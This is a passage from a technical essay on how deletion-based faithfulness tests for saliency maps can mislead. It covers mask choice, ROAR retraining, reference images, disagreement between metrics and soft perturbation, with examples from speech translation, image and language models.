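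Conti and colleagues also propose contrasting a correct translation with a factual error. This contrast would be closest to the work of Tan and colleagues, and would probably run into the same shortage of usable pairs.

### Foils with many possible wordings

Often the alternative of interest is an idea rather than a single word. For example, a doctor might want to know why a chatbot recommended radiation therapy rather than surgery. Each recommendation can be worded in many ways, so the target and the foil are both sets of phrases. The formulas for coverage and flip rate stay the same, but a person or another model has to sort the answers by meaning.

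Sorting errors do the most harm when coverage is low. Suppose a judge sorts 100 answers at each of two deletion levels and mistakes 10% of the answers in the "neither" group for recommendations of surgery:

| | Light damage | Heavy damage |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation therapy (target) | 40 | 8 |
| Surgery (foil) | 10 | 2 |
| Neither | 50 | 90 |
| True flip rate | 10/50 = 20% | 2/10 = 20% |
| "Neither" answers mistaken for surgery | 5 | 9 |
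| Measured flip rate | 15/55 = 27% | 11/19 = 58% |

The measured flip rate more than doubles as the damage increases, although the true rate stays at 20%. A researcher should therefore use hand-sorted answers to estimate the judge's error rate separately at each deletion level. Measuring accuracy only on undamaged answers would not be enough, because they seldom fall in the "neither" group.

A judge can also assess the rest of the output. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) replaces one concept with another in a model's representation of an image, such as a dog with a motorcycle. OpenAI's o4-mini then scores the new caption from 0 to 10 on the prominence of each concept and the coherence of the writing. A specificity score measures how similar the caption is to the original, apart from differences that involve the two concepts. That exception is useful because it could also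 cover changes in Italian gender agreement, but the judge may misjudge which differences follow from the intended change.

Some answers belong to both sets, such as a recommendation of surgery followed by radiation therapy. In Bhattacharjee's experiment, a more successful kind of edit made the new object appear in 59.3% of captions, but only 43.3% named it without naming the old one. More than a quarter of the captions that mentioned the new object therefore mentioned both. Counting answers like these as switches would exaggerate the effect, so they need their own group.

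A researcher could ask the model to choose between the target and the foil instead of writing free text, so that nearly every answer would be one of the two. Direct questions can also reveal effects that a caption leaves out. After the same edit, Bhattacharjee's model answered "yes" for 88.0% of images when asked whether the new object was present. But a model forced to choose cannot indicate that the deletion has left it without a basis for either answer, and its answer to a new question may have different causes from the original text.

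## How masking itself can distort the test

A deletion test removes parts of an input, and the result may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Researchers call such inputs out of distribution. If a classifier's confidence in "cello" drops after part of a photograph is blackened, the black pixels may have hidden the cello, or they may just have disrupted a network trained on ordinary photographs. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) describes this as an underlying problem with both deletion and insertion tests.

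The same doubt applies to *curiosa*. If a mask covers the higher frequencies of the speaker's vowels, the remaining sound might resemble a deeper voice, and the model might write *curioso* for that reason. The mask would then have added misleading evidence for the masculine, but the test assumes that it only removed evidence for the feminine.

### Retraining on masked inputs

If the trouble is that masks are unfamiliar, one remedy is to train a model on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test called remove and retrain, or ROAR:

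1. Make a saliency map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the most salient pixels of each image, say the top 30%, with a constant value.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat for other percentages and other saliency methods.

The new network was trained on masked images, so a fall in accuracy should mean that the masks removed useful information. The best map is the one that lowers accuracy most. Hooker and colleagues found that many popular methods did no better than marking pixels at random. The exceptions were methods that combine the maps of many noisy copies of an image.

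A later ROAR test in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* used CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, and gave similarly poor results for some methods. With maps from Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

The test takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method at each percentage. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) trained only three, but testing eight methods at five percentages still required 120 networks, too many to train on ImageNet. A speech version would also need a map for every training recording, and SPES masks a recording 20,000 times to make one map.

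A more basic objection is that the retrained model is a different model. Suppose the original speech translation model infers the speaker's gender from the word "I". A model retrained with "I" masked throughout its training data can learn to infer gender from the voice in the rest of the recording. Its accuracy would hardly change, so a map that marked "I" would fail the test despite being right about the original model. Hooker and colleagues note that when several inputs are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. ROAR therefore measures how much information the marked features contain that a model can't get elsewhere, not whether a particular model uses those features.

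Retraining can also introduce new evidence. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If a map traces the outline of a cello, deleting those pixels leaves a cello-shaped hole, which the network may recognise as easily as the cello itself.

A map's smoothness also affects its score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR and in ROAD, a related test that avoids retraining. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, for example, Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, did slightly better than the paper's own method, but the gap closed when the researchers smoothed their own maps. Smoothing adds no information about the model. It probably helps because a network can guess isolated missing pixels from their neighbours but can't fill in a large blank.

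### What fills the gap, and how fast it grows

Most researchers therefore keep the original model and must choose what replaces the deleted pixels. This choice affects saliency maps as well as tests. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) studies it with Integrated Gradients, which gradually turns a reference image into the real one and credits each pixel for its part in the resulting change in the model's output. The usual reference is black, so pixels that are black in the photograph don't change and get no credit, even when they matter.

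Kavak and Wachinger replaced the black reference with random noise and left the rest of the method alone. These are their averages over three image collections and two networks:

| Reference image | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| One image of random noise | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| Sixteen images of random noise, results averaged | 0.090 | 0.458 |

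Changing only the reference more than halved the deletion area. For the test, Kavak and Wachinger replaced deleted pixels with the average colour of the training images. If they had used black, the test would have missed the importance of black pixels, as the black-reference maps do, because replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing.

The size of each deletion step can also decide which map wins. Suppose the program deletes a quarter of the image at a time and records the model's probability before the first deletion and after each one. One map gives 0.9, 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The areas under the curves are 0.375 and 0.45, so the first map wins with the smaller area. If the program deletes half the image at a time, it records only 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for the first map and 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 for the second. The areas are then 0.50 and 0.45,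 so the second map wins.

Small steps matter particularly for speech. A test in 5% steps, like the one for SPES, would have missed the early collapse in coverage with the difference scorer.

### When metrics disagree

Because these tests involve so many choices, different tests may rate the same map differently. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) checked whether saliency methods rank in the same order on different images, whether the scores of different methods rise and fall together from image to image, and whether metrics meant to measure the same thing give consistent results. For the model they studied, the metrics were unreliable. They could not determine why, because the model, the saliency method and the metric all affect the score.

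Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) tested a larger selection of metrics in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* and confirmed that the metrics seem to measure different underlying properties. They also found that results on one dataset didn't necessarily hold on another. So a high score on one benchmark is a poor reason to trust a method on a new task.

Tomsett and colleagues recommend using several metrics, and Kavak and Wachinger's comparison of 15 methods on nine metrics shows what this can reveal. One of the methods, Deconvolution, draws almost the same map whichever class it is supposed to explain. On a scale where 1 means identical, its maps for two different classes scored 0.9999. Such a map can't explain why a model chose one class over another. But its highest-scoring pixel fell inside the labelled object 78% of the time, and its average deletion area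 was 0.158, apparently much better than the 0.264 of Integrated Gradients with a black reference. (The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because Deconvolution ran on only one of the two networks.)

Deconvolution did poorly on other metrics. It had the worst insertion area of all 15 methods, and its saliency scores had almost no correlation with the changes in output from masking random groups of pixels. Kavak and Wachinger conclude that it works like an edge detector, finding the contours of objects without tracking what affects the prediction.

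Adding metrics helps only if they can fail for different reasons. If five tests all fill the masked regions with the same colour, they could all make the same mistake, so their agreement would be little more evidence than a single result.

### Building and testing a map with the same masks

Researchers can also design maps to do well on the test, as Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) openly do in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a network to draw maps for a classifier. Each training step picks a random number *k*, keeps the *k* highest-scoring pixels and masks the rest, then adjusts the map-drawing network so that the classifier's output stays close to the original. Over many values of *k*, this maximises the area under the insertion curve.

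Møller and colleagues also show that the insertion and deletion areas sum to one if both tests use the same replacement value, so improving one improves the other. This holds for their formula, in which deletion removes the *least* relevant features first. For example, removing the seven least relevant of ten pixels leaves the same image as inserting the three most relevant. The usual deletion test removes the most salient pixels first and produces different images, so the relation doesn't carry over.

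Ra-NEM's maps scored higher on faithfulness than those of other methods, but this mainly shows that the optimisation worked. Its results on other checks are more informative. The maps remained fairly stable under small changes to the input, and they changed, as they should, when the classifier's weights were randomised.

Optimising for the test doesn't always explain a high score. Kavak and Wachinger criticise another method, DiffIG, for steering its maps with a reward trained on its own test score. But in DiffIG's experiments, 96–99% of the best score remained without the steering. Most of the benefit seems to have come from averaging many maps.

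Spectrogram maps have a milder form of the same circularity. Fucci and colleagues use zeros both to build SPES maps and to test them, whereas Bubble Noise uses noise to build its maps, which were also tested with zeros. A SPES map ranks sounds by what happens when zeros replace them, which is close to what the test measures, so some of its lead over Bubble Noise may come from using zeros in both steps. The method that masks single points also uses zeros, so this bias doesn't affect its comparison with SPES.

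A fairer comparison would test both kinds of map twice, once masking with zeros and once with noise. If SPES did better both times, the match between method and mask could not explain its lead. If each method did better with its own kind of mask, the original result would reflect the choice of mask more than the quality of the maps.

The three scorers in the speech translation experiment all use zeros, so none gains an advantage over the others this way. The circularity matters more for the claim that the marked sounds drive the choice of gender. Zero means average energy here, so masking barely changes a patch that is already close to average. If the model relied on such a patch, the map would give it a low score and the deletion test would not expose the mistake.

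Building a map also requires much heavier masking than testing it. Conti and colleagues analyse only the top 20% of features because they consider the recording too degraded after that for meaningful output, yet every run that contributes to a map masks about half the patches. Losing random patches is probably less harmful than losing the most salient ones, so the two choices don't contradict each other. But the scores reflect the model's behaviour with half the recording missing, which may differ from its behaviour with only a few per cent missing.

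### Training a model to expect masks

Fucci and colleagues have a good reply to the objection that their masked recordings are unnatural, because the speech models they tested had trained on similar inputs. These models were trained with SpecAugment, a common technique for speech models that sets parts of the training spectrograms to zero so that the model learns to handle missing sound. Most image classifiers have no comparable training on images with black squares.

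The reply is more convincing about the mask's value than about its shape. SpecAugment blanks out whole frequency bands and stretches of time, whereas SPES masks scattered, irregular patches. Even if a model was trained on inputs containing zeros, that pattern could still be unlike its training data.

SpecAugment may also make a flip harder to interpret. It masks part of the recording during training but leaves the correct translation unchanged. If a mask hides the cues to the speaker's gender, the model still has to produce *curiosa* or *curioso*, and the best it can do is use other cues or default to the more common form. Training with masks could therefore teach it to default to the masculine. Masked recordings would no longer be unfamiliar to the model, but the flip would reflect a default that the masks had reinforced.

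Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, take the idea further for text. They argue that the common replacements, such as zeros or random tokens, measure how a model extrapolates to inputs it doesn't know. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns by restoring tokens that a program has hidden behind a special mask token. The hidden share varies from none of the text to all of it. Replacing a word with the mask token is then an ordinary input for the model, and the word's importance is

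αᵢ = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x with token *i* masked)

where *ℓ* is the output token's logit.

Madsen and colleagues set two conditions for a faithful explanation. "Validity" means that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs, and "agreement" means that the explanation correctly predicts the effect of the change. A mask familiar from training satisfies only validity. It makes the deletion test a fairer check on a saliency map, but the map may still fail.

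Steerling-8B's benchmark results were within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, so the approach need not greatly reduce a model's performance. But it helps little in explaining an existing model. Fine-tuning that model on masked text would make the masks familiar but would also change the model, which is the same objection raised against ROAR.

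### Silence and white noise

Audio has an apparently natural way to represent missing sound, which is silence. Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026), in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, tested it on nine models that describe videos with sound. They replaced the soundtrack with digital silence, kept the original caption fixed and measured how the logits of its words changed. In two models, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and 4.5, silence raised the logits of the words for sounds and their sources on average. They repeated the experiment on those two models with quiet white noise:

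| Change in the words' average logit | Silence | White noise |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, sources of sound, such as "baby" | +1.20 | −2.15 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, sounds, such as "crying" | +2.98 | +3.54 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6, sources of sound | +0.32 | +0.57 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6, sounds | +0.59 | +0.15 |

For the sources of sound in MiniCPM-o 4.5, the direction of the effect depends on what replaces the audio. The soundtrack seems to have counted against "baby" when it was replaced with silence, and to have supported "baby" when it was replaced with noise. Cascone and colleagues conclude that neither replacement is a neutral way to remove audio.

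The logit of "crying" may have risen as part of a shift shared by all tokens, which would not make the word more probable. Adding three to every token's logit, for example, leaves the probabilities unchanged. In MiniCPM-o 4.5, hiding both the sound and the picture raised the median logit of the words under study from 106.75 to 129.38. Comparing the target's logit with a foil's would cancel any shift common to both.

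The study also found that a model can compensate for missing evidence. Cascone and colleagues use a method called MALT to divide each logit into contributions from the video, the audio and the text. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, silencing the audio reduced its contribution to words for sources of sound by 0.66, but the video's contribution rose by 0.69, so the total hardly changed. A deletion test based only on the output would have suggested that the audio didn't matter, although MALT shows that the model used it when it was present.

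These experiments replaced an entire soundtrack, whereas a saliency test masks small parts of a recording. Cascone and colleagues also tried white noise only on the two models that had reacted strangely to silence, so the reversal may be unusual. Zeros mean silence in an audio waveform but not in a SPES spectrogram, so "set to zero" can describe two very different tests.

### Soft perturbation

Another proposal is to mask words at random, with probabilities that depend on their saliency. Zhao and Shan introduced two measures that do this in 2024, Soft-NS (normalised soft sufficiency) and Soft-NC (normalised soft comprehensiveness). Huang and Chan (2026) examine both in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*.

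Each word has a saliency *sᵢ* between 0 and 1. For Soft-NS, the program keeps the word with probability *sᵢ* and otherwise sets its embedding to zero. For Soft-NC, it removes the word with probability *sᵢ*. It then compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after, using the Hellinger distance:

H = (1/√2) × √[Σ (√pⱼ − √p′ⱼ)²]

Here *pⱼ* is the original probability of token *j* and *p′ⱼ* is its probability after the masking. The distance is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the two sets of likely tokens don't overlap. With *H₀* as the distance when every word is zero, the measures are

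Soft-NS = max(0, H₀ − H_keep) / H₀

Soft-NC = H_remove / H₀

If blanking the whole text gives a distance of 0.8 and keeping the salient words gives 0.2, Soft-NS is 0.75. Higher is better for both measures.

The weakness is that the scores decide how many words survive as well as which ones. A map that gives most words a high score keeps most of the text, so the output naturally stays close to the original. Huang and Chan demonstrated this with film reviews and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model:

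| Map | Expected words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's method | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Simple gradients | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |

On Soft-NS, random scores beat every method in the table except Grad-ELLM. The evidence for a similar bias in Soft-NC is weaker, because random scores removed about four times as many words as the three established methods but did no better.

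Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power *α*, chosen separately for each map so that the average comes out at a fixed target *π*:

(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π

where *m* is the number of words. Suppose one map scores four words 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and another scores them 0.81, 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04. The order is the same, but the original test would keep 2.4 words on average with one map and 1.74 with the other. With *π* at 0.435, the higher-scoring map gets an *α* of 2 and the other an *α* of 1. Their scores are then identical, and so are their expected results. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of *π* from 0.05 to 0.95 and calculate the area under the curve.

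Across five datasets and two language models, the corrected Soft-NS ranked random scores last on average, as a sensible measure should. No method was clearly best. Grad-ELLM had the best average on the corrected Soft-NC for both models, but its lead for one was only 0.520 to 0.517. For the other it led by 0.919 to 0.887, but it would have come fourth without BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions.

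On BoolQ, every method scored above 1.5 on the corrected Soft-NC with that model, including random scores at 1.89. A score above 1 means that removing some of the words changed the output more than removing all of them, which would be hard to explain if masking only removed evidence. Partly masked text may have pushed the model towards answers that neither the full text nor a blank one would produce. Alternatively, the blank text may give nearly the same answer as the full text, which would make *H₀* very small and inflate the ratio.

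Random scores can also still beat the saliency methods after the correction. On short film reviews with one of the models, random scores had the best corrected Soft-NC of any method. Huang and Chan report that the saliency methods generally beat random scores only when *π* was above about 0.5, and they don't know why.

Soft perturbation doesn't make the inputs natural either. In Huang and Chan's formula, each random draw sets some embeddings to zero and leaves the others intact, so the model still receives incomplete text. They list this as a limitation. Conti and colleagues delete a fixed percentage of a spectrogram, so the amounts deleted are equal from the start, at least when measured by area.

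### What coverage can detect

Coverage shows when a mask is so strange that the speech translation model writes neither *curiosa* nor *curioso*, a problem that a classifier's output can't reveal.

But a strange input can also leave the translation intact apart from the gender. If the mask makes the voice sound deeper, the model may still recognise every word and change only the gender. Coverage and flip rate would both be 100%, exactly as if the map were faithful and the mask had removed the evidence for the feminine. Reading the translation wouldn't help, since only the gender would be wrong.

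Trying different replacements would help tell these cases apart. A researcher could fill the same regions in turn with average energy, noise and sound copied from elsewhere in the recording. If about 70% of the covered feminine words became masculine with every filling, the choice of filling would be an unlikely cause. If 70% changed with average energy but only 20% with noise, at similar coverage, the filling would matter at least as much as the missing sounds.

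The gender probes that Fucci and colleagues trained offer another check. If a deletion only removes evidence, a probe's prediction should become uncertain. If the probe confidently labels a woman's masked recording as a man's, the mask has probably created evidence for the masculine. But the probe was trained on intact recordings, so masking could distort its predictions too.

Instead of masking the marked sounds, a researcher could also replace them with the same words in a man's voice, matched for timing and loudness. The recording would contain only natural speech, apart from the joins. A switch to *curioso* would show that the voice in those places can change the gender. It would not show what the model does when the evidence is missing, because the new voice supplies its own evidence.
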